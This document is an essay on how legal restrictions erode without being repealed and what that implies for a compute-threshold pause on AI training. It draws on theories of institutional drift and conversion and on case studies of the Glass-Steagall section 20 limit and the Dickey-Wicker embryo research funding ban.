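# How technology restrictions weaken without being repealed, and what that means for a pause on AI training

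## How a rule can weaken while it stays on the books

A legal restriction can stay on the books unchanged and still lose much of its force. A standard example is the US federal minimum wage. Congress sets it in dollars and does not tie it to inflation, so the wage buys less in every year that prices rise and Congress does nothing. *The Gradual Effects of Statutory Interpretation*, a paper on the US Supreme Court and slow policy change, points out that a 2007 law set the rate at $7.25 an hour and that it was still $7.25 in 2021. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) observe in *Drift and conversion* that opponents of a higher minimum needed only to prevent an update, not to repeal anything.

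Restrictions on technology can also weaken without being repealed. Legislatures and treaty conferences write them for the technology of the time, and officials then apply them for years. Exceptions multiply, officials interpret a key term more loosely, inspectors run short of money, or engineers find ways to do the restricted thing that the wording does not cover. This matters for AI policy because several groups have proposed pausing AI development by setting a numerical limit on the computation anyone may use to train a model.

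### Training compute and a pause built on it

Developers build a modern AI model by training it. Software feeds the model examples and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its output improves. One arithmetic step in training is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a 4 followed by 24 zeros. FLOPS, with a final S, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips in operations per second, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains. A chip running at 10^15 operations a second would take about 32 years to perform 10^24 of them, while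 a thousand such chips working together without losses would take under twelve days.

Governments worry about what a model can do, but developers often learn this only after they have trained the model, or even released it, which is too late if it can cause serious harm or a thief can copy it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives this as the reason for using compute, the amount of arithmetic used in training, as a stand-in for capability. It adds that a high threshold burdens only the few companies able to afford the largest training runs. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that regulators can quantify compute, detect it and deny people access to it, and that only a few firms make the chips. But compute is an input, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes it as a coarse measure whose link with capability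 shifts as better training methods get more ability out of the same compute. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, or by fine-tuning it, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore treats a compute threshold only as a useful first screen. Other measures have gaps too. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for the rival developer Anthropic that loss takes no account of the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science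 problems.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a ban applies, and a compute-threshold pause is a temporary ban on training above it. Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, have drafted a treaty for such a pause. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares bans with thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so some would allow runs up to a thousand times larger. Scher and colleagues expect their pause to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades, and they acknowledge that models trained at the limit will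 become more capable over that time, "potentially much more". For that reason, the draft also restricts research into better training methods and allows the parties to change the thresholds later.

### Social programmes that shrank without cuts

The theory of how rules weaken without being repealed grew out of research on the welfare state. In the 1990s the political scientist Paul Pierson compared British and American conservatives' efforts to cut social programmes and concluded that the programmes had largely survived. He argued that cuts were politically difficult because they impose concentrated losses on people who will fight them, in return for gains that few people notice, and because popular programmes have organised defenders. Many scholars came to agree that welfare states were under strain but secure.

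Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, accepted that most US welfare programmes had resisted cuts but found that they served their purpose less well than before. Lawmakers had designed them for families whose main risk was a male breadwinner losing his job. By the end of the twentieth century, layoffs were more often permanent, work was less secure, and divorce and single parenthood were more common. The programmes did not cover most of these risks, so families increasingly bore them alone even though Congress had abolished little.

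Hacker's clearest case is a clause in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, a pensions law that Congress passed in 1974. The clause exempted from state regulation any health plan that an employer financed directly. Almost nobody noticed it. At the time, most employers bought cover from independent insurers, who pooled medical risks across many firms, and the states had sole authority over those insurers. Companies then realized they could escape state rules and stop sharing risk with other firms by financing their own plans, and they rushed to do so. The exemption later hindered states that tried to extend health coverage. To preserve it, employers only had to keep Congress from revising the law. They managed this fairly easily because they had lobbying strength, the subject was complicated, and Congress finds it difficult to act.

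An analyst who counts only enacted changes will miss a rule that weakens while it stays on the books. Hacker makes the same complaint about accounts of the failed US health reform of the early 1990s, which treat the defeat as a non-event. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in the *Introduction* to a volume on the political economies of rich democracies, found that scholars across their field tended to understate change or to classify whatever change they saw as minor adjustment.

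### Four modes of gradual change

In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen tried to turn Streeck and Thelen's classification of four modes of change into an explanation.

Displacement means removing old rules and introducing new ones. Repeal is its clearest form, but displacement can also be slow, as when market institutions in China developed in competition with state control and drew people away from it.

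Layering means adding new rules on top of or beside old ones. Each amendment can be small, but together they can add up to a large change. For example, legislators can add a voucher scheme to a system of neighbourhood schools without abolishing any school, but over time the vouchers may draw away the pupils and local money the schools depend on.

Drift occurs when a rule's effect changes because circumstances have changed and nobody has updated the rule. Japan, for example, did little to adjust its electoral districts as voters moved to the cities, so a rural vote came to count for more than an urban one. The Liberal Democratic Party long benefited from this imbalance.

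Conversion also leaves a rule's text unchanged, but someone applies the rule in a new way. Hacker and colleagues give the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which outlawed combinations "in restraint of trade". Congress aimed it at business trusts, but corporations persuaded federal courts that union organising restrained trade, and so turned the law against organised labour.

Mahoney and Thelen separate the modes by four questions, reworded slightly here:

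| | Displacement | Layering | Drift | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone remove the old rules? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does anyone neglect the old rules? | – | No | Yes | No |
| Does the impact or enactment of the old rules change? | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does anyone introduce new rules? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The dashes mark questions that no longer apply once the old rule is gone. Drift and conversion differ only in the row on neglect, because drift happens when people who could have maintained the rule fail to, while conversion happens when people actively exploit its ambiguity. The "no" for layering in the third row is hard to reconcile with the accompanying text, where Mahoney and Thelen write that additions change how the original rules structure behaviour. The sensible reading is that officials keep applying the old rule as before, but the addition changes the effect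 of applying it.

### Who can block and who can interpret

In this theory, which mode prevails depends on two conditions. The first is whether the rule's defenders can veto change, either because they are powerful or because the political system offers many points at which to stop a proposal. The second is how much discretion officials and courts have in interpreting or enforcing the rule. Officials have considerable discretion in deciding whether someone claiming a benefit is "actively seeking work", for example, but almost none in applying a pension formula.

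When vetoes are strong and a rule leaves little discretion, its opponents can neither remove it nor reinterpret it. They can still try to add new rules alongside it, because a veto that protects the old text does not necessarily extend to new text. This predicted form of change is called layering. For example, Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary private ones, which conservatives hope will gradually shift the balance away from the public system. The typical agent of layering obeys the existing rules while working to replace them eventually.

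Mahoney and Thelen predict drift where vetoes are strong and officials have wide discretion over enforcement. They assume that a veto covers the way officials apply a rule as well as its text, so defenders can block an open attempt to turn the rule to new purposes. But a veto can't make anyone act to keep the rule effective as conditions change, and where enforcement is discretionary, a gap can open between the rule and what people do. The people who drive this kind of change typically benefit from the rule while undermining it. In Kenya, fraudsters sold forged land documents to buyers who trusted the new system of land titles, and politicians let them carry on. The fraud depended on public trust in the documents, which each forgery weakened.

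When a rule's defenders have weak vetoes and its wording leaves little discretion, opponents replace the rule outright, which is called displacement. They cannot exploit the precise wording, but the defenders cannot stop them from replacing it.

Conversion, in which opponents redirect a rule instead of replacing it, happens where vetoes are weak and discretion is high. Redirecting the rule is then easier than replacing it, and nobody can stop the new reading. In 1981, a Socialist government in France passed the Auroux laws to strengthen unions by giving workers more of a voice in the workplace. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to set up company-level bodies that competed with the unions, and collective bargaining grew weaker.

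These are tendencies, and the classification is less settled than a two-by-two table makes it look. Mahoney and Thelen adapted theirs from later work by Hacker, whose 2004 article contains an earlier version, and the two versions assign a different outcome to every cell:

| Defenders' power to block | Discretion | Mahoney and Thelen | Hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Low | Layering | Drift |
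| Strong | High | Drift | Conversion |
| Weak | Low | Displacement | Layering |
| Weak | High | Conversion | Formal revision |

Hacker disagrees with Mahoney and Thelen partly about the axes and partly about what drift means. Hacker's political barrier protects only a rule's formal text, so conversion can happen despite it, and Hacker's other axis combines discretion with the strength of a policy's supporters. By drift, Hacker means that a firm rule stays the same while the world changes, so the rule's firmness is part of the problem. Mahoney and Thelen also count lax enforcement as drift, which requires officials to have discretion.

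The difference matters in practice for a compute limit. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP leaves officials little to interpret, at least in the number itself. If the ban is in a treaty that is hard to amend, Hacker's version predicts that the number will go out of date, while Mahoney and Thelen's predicts that exceptions will accumulate around it. Both could happen to the same treaty. Different parts of a pause could also fall in different cells, because approving mid-sized training runs takes much more judgement than applying the ban on large ones.

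### Why blocking is easier than repeal

*The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) gives the fullest explanation of drift. American institutions favour the status quo, so preventing an update to a law is much easier than assembling the support to pass one, and party polarisation has widened the difference. When a law drifts, this advantage passes from the law's supporters to its opponents. The supporters, who once had to block repeal, now have to pass an update, while the opponents can wait.

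Blocking an update is also harder to see than a repeal, because it often has no sponsors or recorded vote. That suits anyone whose aims are unpopular. Campaigners who want voters to object must first persuade them that things would have gone differently if Congress had acted. That argument is hard to put briefly, and Galvin and Hacker find that organised groups and well-placed politicians, far more than voters, do the fighting over drift. Drift is also slow, so by the time people recognise it, those who gain from the drifted policy may be strong enough to keep it in place.

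A law can drift without anyone planning it. Supporters may lack the numbers to update it, or may put off the update while they work on something else. Galvin and Hacker expect most drift where politics is polarised, where there are many effective veto points and where a law has weak provisions for updating itself. Legislators know that laws can drift, which is why they try to index benefits to inflation. An indexed benefit rises automatically, so opponents have to act to stop it. Drift also leaves some people worse off, and they organise in response. Of the four US policies that the article follows, health care and welfare drifted until Congress passed major reforms, while labour law and disability insurance stayed in stalemate.

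Galvin and Hacker draw their evidence from US domestic policy, and a treaty would have different vetoes, but the asymmetry should hold wherever several parties must agree to a change. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in amendments to their draft treaty so that it can adapt quickly, and they start with an executive council of two, the United States and China. Having so few parties makes it easier to lower the compute limit as training methods improve, but equally easy to raise it.

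### Exemptions, waivers, definitions, enforcement and numbers

Officials and lobbyists work on particular provisions and budgets, and a single change to either can weaken a rule in more than one of the ways described above.

An exemption leaves a class of actors or activities out of a rule in advance. If lawmakers add one after the rule is in force, that is layering. An example would be exempting military models from a training pause while keeping the pause's threshold. An exemption in the original text can also cover very little at first and grow as people rearrange their affairs to qualify for it, as American employers did with the pensions law of 1974. This was drift, because nobody had added anything to the law.

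A waiver allows, case by case, something the rule otherwise forbids, and a licence under a general ban works the same way. Creating a new power to grant waivers is layering. Using an existing power more generously is conversion, because the wording stays the same but officials apply it differently. The draft treaty in effect sets up a licensing scheme for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and an authority might approve one application in ten or nine in ten without any change to the text.

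Redefinition changes what a key term or number covers. Courts and agencies convert a rule when they reinterpret its terms, as the judges did with "restraint of trade". A legislature that adds to a statutory definition is layering, and one that replaces the definition has displaced that part of the rule. Even a compute limit set as a single number can be redefined, because someone has to decide what counts as one training run. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* warns that developers could claim they spread their compute across several models, or that much of it contributed nothing to the final system. Developers can also start from an existing model or reuse its components, and then the total depends on whether the earlier compute counts.

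Under-enforcement means that the enforcer applies a rule less than its text requires because it lacks money, staff, access or will. Galvin and Hacker class it as drift when the number of inspectors fails to keep up with the activity they inspect. Mahoney and Thelen use the term more broadly, citing as examples the US agencies for workplace safety and labour relations, whose results vary widely with the president in office. Those examples look more like conversion, because an agency whose new head decides that a class of violation no longer merits action has reinterpreted its rule rather than neglected it for lack of inspectors. Galvin and Hacker confine drift to cases where interpretation stays fixed, but they grant that drift and conversion often overlap, and in practice staff cuts and changes of attitude tend to happen together.

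An outdated number is the clearest case of drift. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, a training run at a fixed compute limit *T* achieves what a run of *T* × *g*^*t* would have achieved at the start. If *g* were 3, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would after two years allow models that originally required 9 × 10^24 FLOP. To keep the permitted capability constant, the limit would have to fall to *T* / *g*^*t*, or about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in this example. Leaving the limit unchanged is therefore a decision to permit more capable models, whether or not anyone sees it that way.

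Some of this has already happened. In mid-2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* described 10^26 FLOP as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny of the most advanced models. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, some of which pushed the frontier of capabilities, were trained with no more compute than that. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news "really bad" for proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. The news is worse for a threshold fixed in advance than for one that somebody has the power and the will to lower.

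### A test for erosion

A restriction erodes without repeal when it formally remains in force but comes to restrain less of what it was meant to restrain. This can be detected by comparing what the rule restrains in practice with the purpose its makers stated, rather than with its text. Under drift and conversion the text does not change at all, and under layering it may grow longer and look stricter while the additions let more through. Hacker judged social programmes in this way, by their effects as well as their rules, because he saw a welfare state as consisting of aims as well as the means of achieving them.

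Applying the test requires choosing the right quantity to measure. For the minimum wage, it is what an hour's pay will buy. For a training pause meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, it is the capability of the strongest model that a developer can still train, either lawfully or without much risk of getting caught. Counting violations would not work, because a rule that has come to permit nearly everything has very few violators.

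A rule's purpose can be unclear. Mahoney and Thelen point out that rules often emerge from compromises between people who agreed on the means but had different goals. One government might join a pause because it fears losing control of AI, and another to keep a rival from getting ahead. A change that defeats one aim may serve the other. The test then gives a different answer for each purpose, so anyone using it has to say which purpose they mean.

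Gradual change does not always weaken a rule. Two of the four policies that Galvin and Hacker studied, welfare and disability insurance, expanded as they drifted. Congress made the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission weak more or less on purpose, but officials, civil rights groups and courts then read its founding law so broadly that the law became the basis of one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. A fixed compute limit might likewise catch more harmless projects as computing gets cheaper and ordinary firms train larger models, even while it fails to catch dangerous models that need less compute. The limit would then cover more projects but restrain the real danger less, and only that loss of restraint is erosion.

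Loosening a rule because the danger proved smaller is not erosion either. If good evidence shows, three years into a pause, that models trained with ten times the permitted compute are safe, the authority can raise the limit tenfold and the pause will still serve its purpose. The pause does erode if the limit stays where it was while better methods make the same compute ten times as productive and nobody has learned anything new about safety. In real disputes, the people who want a looser rule are often the ones who say the danger has shrunk, and they may be right. It helps to know whether the evidence came before the demand for loosening, and whether anyone without a stake in the answer has checked it.

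## A number reinterpreted upward: the Glass-Steagall limit on bank securities business, 1987 to 1999

In 1933 the US Congress barred banks from affiliating with companies "engaged principally" in the securities business, without saying how much business that meant. In 1987 the Federal Reserve, which regulates companies that own banks, interpreted the phrase as a percentage of revenue. Over the next ten years it raised the percentage from 5 to 25, while the wording of the statute stayed the same. An agency with the power to revise an AI compute threshold could likewise raise it without any change to the statute.

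### What Congress left open

After the stock market crash of 1929, many in Congress blamed banks that had used their credit and their customers' trust to speculate in securities. Four sections of the Banking Act of 1933, usually called the Glass-Steagall Act, separated banking from the securities business. Section 16 stopped banks from underwriting most securities, meaning taking on a new issue of shares or bonds to sell to investors. It exempted federal government bonds and the general bonds of states and cities. Section 21 stopped securities firms from taking deposits, and section 32 stopped banks from sharing directors or staff with firms "primarily engaged" in securities. Section 20 covered a bank's affiliates, which are companies under the same ownership as the bank, and used the phrase "engaged principally".

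Those words were a compromise, because Senator Carter Glass had wanted to abolish securities affiliates. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Securities Industry Association v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System* (1988), section 21 also said "engaged principally" at first. Senator Bulkley had "principally" deleted because the large investment houses had so many lines of business that securities might not count as the principal one. The word stayed in section 20, so an affiliate could do some securities business.

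For half a century, nobody had to decide how much underwriting a bank's affiliate could do before it was "principally engaged" in it. Senator William Proxmire (1987) recalled in a letter to the Fed that banks had promptly sold or closed their securities affiliates after 1933, and that none had tried to keep one by arguing that it was not principally engaged in underwriting. Pressure on the limit came later, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* (2016) explains. In the 1970s, inflation pushed market interest rates above the legal cap on what banks could pay depositors, and savers moved their money to funds run by securities firms. Large companies also began to borrow by selling short-term IOUs called commercial paper, which for some was cheaper than a bank loan. Banks asked their regulators for permission to follow their customers into these markets.

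### Five per cent in 1987

Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Bankers Trust each owned a subsidiary that dealt in government bonds. The banks asked the Federal Reserve to let these subsidiaries underwrite commercial paper, mortgage-backed securities and municipal revenue bonds, which a city repays from the income of a particular project. On 30 April 1987 the Fed's governors approved the applications by three votes to two.

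The majority decided that "securities" in section 20 meant only "ineligible" securities, those that a bank could not underwrite itself. Government bonds were eligible, so revenue from them did not count against an affiliate. It did count towards the affiliate's total revenue, which later mattered a great deal.

The banks also wanted "principally" to mean an affiliate's largest activity, or more than half of its business. The Federal Reserve (1987) refused, because this reading would have let banks join with the country's largest investment houses, which section 20 was meant to prevent. It held that an affiliate was "engaged principally" in any activity that was substantial, and it measured this by ineligible revenue as a share of total revenue, averaged over two years. The Fed placed the ceiling for an insubstantial share between 5 and 10 per cent, a range taken from its past practice under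 section 32. It set the initial limit at 5 per cent and promised a review within a year. The banks had proposed limits of 10 to 15 per cent, but the Fed wrote in its order that at those levels their affiliates would be "clearly engaged principally" in securities.

The approval came with twenty conditions, known as firewalls. Each affiliate needed its own capital and offices and could not share directors or staff with the bank. The bank could not lend in support of the securities its affiliate was selling. The Fed also capped each affiliate at 5 per cent of the national market in each type of security.

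The Fed's chairman, Paul Volcker, and Governor Wayne Angell dissented, although they favoured the policy. They thought government bonds were plainly securities, so a subsidiary that dealt only in them was wholly engaged in the forbidden business. They warned that the majority's reading could legally allow banks to affiliate with some of the country's principal investment houses. Proxmire, who chaired the Senate banking committee, also favoured wider powers for banks, but he had told Volcker in January that only Congress could grant them and that approval would make section 20 "a toothless tiger".

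### The courts and Congress

The Securities Industry Association, which represented the firms facing new competition, sued. In February 1988 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the phrase "engaged principally" intrinsically ambiguous and, under the deference that courts then gave to agencies, asked only whether the Fed's reading was reasonable. It accepted both the exclusion of government bonds and the range of 5 to 10 per cent. When one holding company asked for a higher figure to suit its own circumstances, the judges answered that section 20 must at some point set "a hard and fast limit". But they struck down the cap on an affiliate's market share, reasoning that Congress had worried about the solvency of banks and that the cap did nothing more to protect it.

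Congress never settled the question in these years. In 1984 the Senate passed a bill to allow three of the four kinds of securities that the Fed would approve in 1987, but it did not become law. Proxmire saw the bill as evidence that everyone had thought a new statute necessary. In August 1987 Congress imposed a moratorium on new securities powers, but it lasted only until 1 March 1988, after which the Fed's orders could take effect. The San Francisco Fed's *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers* reports that a later attempt to repeal the Act also failed, shortly before the Fed proposed in 1996 to ease its restrictions on the affiliates.

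This is conversion, and it arose under the conditions that Hacker's version of the theory predicts. The text was hard to amend in either direction, and the agency had wide discretion to interpret it.

### Ten per cent, then twenty-five

In January 1989 the Fed allowed five holding companies to underwrite corporate bonds and shares as well, with tighter firewalls and a year's delay for shares. That September it raised the revenue limit to 10 per cent for all affiliates. Bankers had complained that the 5 per cent limit interfered with normal business decisions. But *Bank Powers* (1990), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency, put ineligible revenue at about 3 per cent of the affiliates' gross revenue in June 1989, so on average they were still below the old limit.

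The Fed then changed the calculation twice, according to its *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996). The affiliates' government bonds tended to be shorter-term than their ineligible securities. When short-term interest rates fell relative to long-term ones, eligible revenue shrank and the ineligible share rose, even if an affiliate's mix of business stayed the same. In January 1993 the Fed offered an alternative test that adjusted revenue for changes in interest rates since 1989. Only five affiliates were using it by late 1996, because it required expensive systems. In 1996 the Fed also began to treat the interest on most investment-grade bonds as eligible. If an affiliate had total revenue of $1 billion, of which $100 million was ineligible, and $30 million of that was interest on such bonds, its ineligible share would have dropped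 from 10 to 7 per cent.

On 20 December 1996 the Fed raised the limit to 25 per cent, effective the following March, and dropped the interest-rate test. It said that it was keeping its definition of "principally" and still measuring by revenue, but that nine years of supervision had shown 10 per cent to be too strict. Markets had also changed. Fees and trading margins were higher on corporate bonds and shares than on the securities the Fed had approved in 1987, so the same amount of activity produced more ineligible revenue. Competition had cut brokerage commissions, a source of eligible revenue, and interest rates had also pushed up the ineligible share.

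None of the opponents who commented on the proposal disputed this account of the markets, but the argument is weaker than it looks. Affiliates were earning the higher fees because the Fed had let them into those markets in 1989. And the Fed had chosen revenue as its measure in 1987 partly because revenue reflects risk, since riskier securities carry higher fees. In 1996 the Fed acknowledged this link but replied that the extra revenue remained after losses, and credited it to skill in research, pricing and selling.

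Changes in the market also don't explain why the new figure should be 25 per cent. The Fed based that figure on the meaning of "principally", arguing that a business is not a firm's principal one if three-quarters of its activity lies elsewhere. It added that New York's banking regulator used 25 per cent under a state law with the same wording, but New York had taken that position in December 1986, four months before the Fed found 10 to 15 per cent clearly excessive. The Fed also raised its guideline under section 32 from 10 to 25 per cent, although it had taken its original range from that guideline.

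### What each limit allowed

Take an affiliate with total revenue of $1 billion a year:

| Limit | In force from | Most ineligible revenue | Eligible revenue needed | Ineligible revenue allowed per $100 of eligible revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1987 orders | $50 million | $950 million | $5.26 |
| 10% | September 1989 | $100 million | $900 million | $11.11 |
| 25% | March 1997 | $250 million | $750 million | $33.33 |

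The last column shows how much ineligible business an affiliate could do for a given amount of eligible business. An affiliate with eligible revenue *E* under a limit *p* could earn at most *E* × *p* / (1 − *p*) from ineligible securities. With $900 million of eligible revenue, it could earn $100 million under the 10 per cent limit and $300 million under the 25 per cent limit, so multiplying the limit by 2.5 tripled the permitted ineligible business.

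A bank could also enlarge *E*. Suppose the same affiliate is at its 10 per cent limit, and its parent moves a government bond business with $900 million of revenue out of the bank and into the affiliate. Eligible revenue is now $1.8 billion, so the affiliate may earn $200 million from ineligible securities instead of $100 million, even though the group has no more eligible business than before. At a 25 per cent limit, the enlarged affiliate could earn $600 million from them.

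The first affiliates consisted largely of government bond businesses that the holding companies had moved out of their banks. The Fed had acknowledged in 1987 that holding companies could use such transfers to deliberately create a large base of eligible activity, and it relied on the cap on market share to limit an affiliate however large it became. When the court struck down the cap, the Fed lost that check but kept the percentage limit. Officials of regional banks later told GAO that they had to put activities that did not belong together into one subsidiary, because otherwise its revenue was too small to make ineligible business worthwhile.

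### From reinterpretation to repeal

In 1996 securities firms objected that a 25 per cent limit would let banks affiliate with the country's largest investment banks. The Fed doubted this because the large firms in its sample appeared to exceed the limit, though it admitted that their published figures made this hard to judge. It also argued that the objection was irrelevant, because the test was whether the limit would have allowed the bank affiliates of the 1920s. It believed that many of those had earned more than a quarter of their income from underwriting and dealing. Yet in 1987 the Fed had rejected the banks' reading of "principally" partly because it would lead to alliances with major investment houses.

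In 1998 Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurance group that owned the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney. According to Wikipedia's archived article *Glass–Steagall Act*, the Fed's existing reading of section 20 already allowed Citibank to be affiliated with Salomon Smith Barney. The insurance business was the harder legal problem, because a different statute, the Bank Holding Company Act, gave the merged group a limited time to sell it unless Congress changed the law. Congress changed it in 1999 with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which repealed sections 20 and 32 and let the owners of banks also own insurers and securities firms. Sections 16 and 21 remained in force, so a bank still could not underwrite most securities itself.

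Reinterpreting a rule can make it easier to repeal by leaving less for repeal to change. By the end of 1996 the Fed had authorised 41 securities affiliates, and their owners had businesses to protect and a record to cite. The rule had also become less useful to the securities firms that had defended it in court. In 1996 they complained that the higher limit would put them at a disadvantage against banks, and called for Congress to reform the whole system. Their trade association also feared that the higher limit could make reform less likely, because banks that had already won most of what they wanted from the Fed might stop supporting legislation. If banks did withdraw support, that did not prevent repeal three years later. The order of events doesn't prove that the Fed's decisions caused the repeal, because the changes in financial markets that led to the reinterpretation also gave Congress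 reasons to act.

### Whether the Fed emptied the rule

In the Fed's defence, the statute allowed affiliates some securities business without saying how much. The Fed proceeded in stages, and GAO approved, contrasting this with the savings and loan industry, where many firms had expanded quickly into new activities under poor supervision. By 1990 regulators had found no bank harmed by its affiliate, although GAO thought it too early to judge the risks. The Fed also cited studies suggesting that Congress had been wrong about the 1920s and that bonds underwritten by bank affiliates had performed at least as well as others. It still treated the statute's text as a constraint. When several commenters asked in 1996 for a limit of about 50 per cent on the ground that this would be safe, the Fed replied that low risk alone could not justify a higher limit under section 20.

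How far section 20 had weakened before Congress repealed it depends on what it was for. If it was meant to keep banks and major investment houses under separate ownership, it had eroded badly, because it did not stop the largest such combination. If it was meant to protect depositors, the answer is less clear. The firewalls may have protected them better than a percentage limit could, but the good record that the Fed cited came from affiliates operating under limits of 5 and 10 per cent, so it is weak evidence about the safety of a 25 per cent limit.

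Some critics blame the repeal for causing or worsening the financial crisis of 2007–2008, while others think the crisis would have happened anyway. The Congressional Research Service considers the historical evidence inconclusive, partly because the 1933 law that separated the two businesses also created federal deposit insurance, which may better explain why bank runs became rarer.

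## Redefining the restricted thing: human embryo research

The Federal Reserve loosened its rule by changing the number that a phrase stood for. In human embryo research, the disputes are about what the restricted thing is. Government lawyers read a US ban on federal funding narrowly, which allowed funding for work that the ban's wording could have covered. A limit on how long scientists may grow embryos did not cover a new kind of laboratory structure, because its drafters had not foreseen one.

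### A spending ban and a new kind of cell

Since 1996 Congress has attached the Dickey-Wicker Amendment to the yearly law that funds the Department of Health and Human Services. It bars the use of that money to create embryos for research, or for "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed", discarded or exposed to more than a set level of risk. It does not restrict privately funded research. According to the federal appeals court in Washington, in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2011), Congress acted chiefly to stop President Clinton from following the advice of a panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, which had recommended funding research on embryos created for fertility treatment.

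In 1998 researchers at the University of Wisconsin produced the first stable supply of human embryonic stem cells, without money from the department. These cells can develop into nearly any of the 200 or so cell types in the body. Scientists obtain them by removing the inner part of an embryo, which destroys the embryo. The cells then keep dividing in culture as a "line", and other laboratories can use them for years without destroying another embryo. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, asked the department's general counsel, Harriet Rabb, whether NIH could fund such work.

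In *Federal Funding for Research Involving Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, Rabb (1999) concluded that the amendment's funding ban did not apply to research using these cells. The amendment defined a human embryo as an "organism" produced from human sex cells or ordinary body cells by fertilisation, cloning or any other means. Congress had not defined "organism", so Rabb used a scientific definition from a technical dictionary, "an individual able to carry out all the functions of life". A stem cell can turn into a blood cell or an insulin-producing cell, but it cannot carry out all of those functions. It was also not an embryo in the ordinary sense, because it could not grow into a human being in a womb.

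Few people disputed that stem cells were not organisms. At a Senate hearing the month before, every expert who answered the question agreed, including a representative of the country's Catholic bishops. But the amendment applies to research in which embryos "are destroyed", and someone has to destroy an embryo before anyone can study its stem cells. Whether that destruction is part of the later research depends on the meaning of "research", which Rabb did not discuss. In February, members of the U.S. Congress (1999) protested to the health secretary that the NIH was about to fund work that relied on the destruction of embryos. The NIH director had argued in a statement (NIH, 1999) that federal involvement would make the research more open and bring more oversight.

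### One text, several policies

Congress renewed the amendment every year, while presidents and judges changed what it allowed in practice:

| Date | Decision | Stem cell lines that federally funded researchers could use |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | NIH guidelines under Clinton | Lines that others had already derived, though NIH made no grants before Clinton left office |
| August 2001 | President Bush's policy | About 60 lines that already existed |
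| July 2009 | NIH guidelines under President Obama | Old or new lines from surplus fertility-clinic embryos that unpaid donors gave with written consent |
| August 2010 | District court injunction | None under the 2009 guidelines, until the appeals court suspended the order |

None of these policies allowed federal money to pay for deriving the cells. Bush's cut-off date also limited federal support to lines from embryos that scientists had already destroyed, so destroying another embryo could not produce an eligible line. From 2009, newly derived lines could qualify, so a grant to use stem cells could increase demand for new lines.

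### The courts and the word "research"

James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, who worked only with adult stem cells, sued in 2009. The courts let the suit proceed because the two competed with embryonic stem cell researchers for NIH grants. In August 2010 a district judge ruled that the amendment unambiguously barred funding for research with embryonic stem cells, no matter when the cells had been derived.

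The appeals court reversed this in April 2011 by two votes to one. It applied a two-step test from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. Judges first asked whether Congress had settled the question. If the statute was ambiguous, they had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if they would have chosen another. The Fed had benefited from the same deference in 1988.

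The majority found the text ambiguous because "research" could mean either a single project or a long process that begins with deriving the cells. It then found NIH's narrower reading reasonable. Congress had written of research in which embryos "are" destroyed, not research for which they "were" destroyed. Congress had also kept renewing the amendment, knowing that the department had funded stem cell research since 2001.

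Judge Karen Henderson dissented and accused the majority of "linguistic jujitsu". She argued that research is a systematic inquiry and that deriving the cells is its first step. One half of the amendment barred money for the "creation" of embryos for research purposes, which is a single act. She argued that Congress could have barred money for their destruction in the same way, but chose the broader word "research" instead.

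When the case returned, the D.C. Circuit held in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012) that the earlier ruling was binding. The court also rejected the argument that NIH was putting more embryos at risk by raising demand for new lines, because the amendment does not forbid research that merely creates an incentive to destroy embryos. Yet two of the three judges, Henderson and Janice Rogers Brown, thought NIH had deserved no deference in the first place, because the amendment covers several departments and Congress had not put any one of them in charge of interpreting it. Henderson would have struck down the guidelines, while Brown would have upheld them without deference, because Congress had repeatedly left the executive's reading alone.

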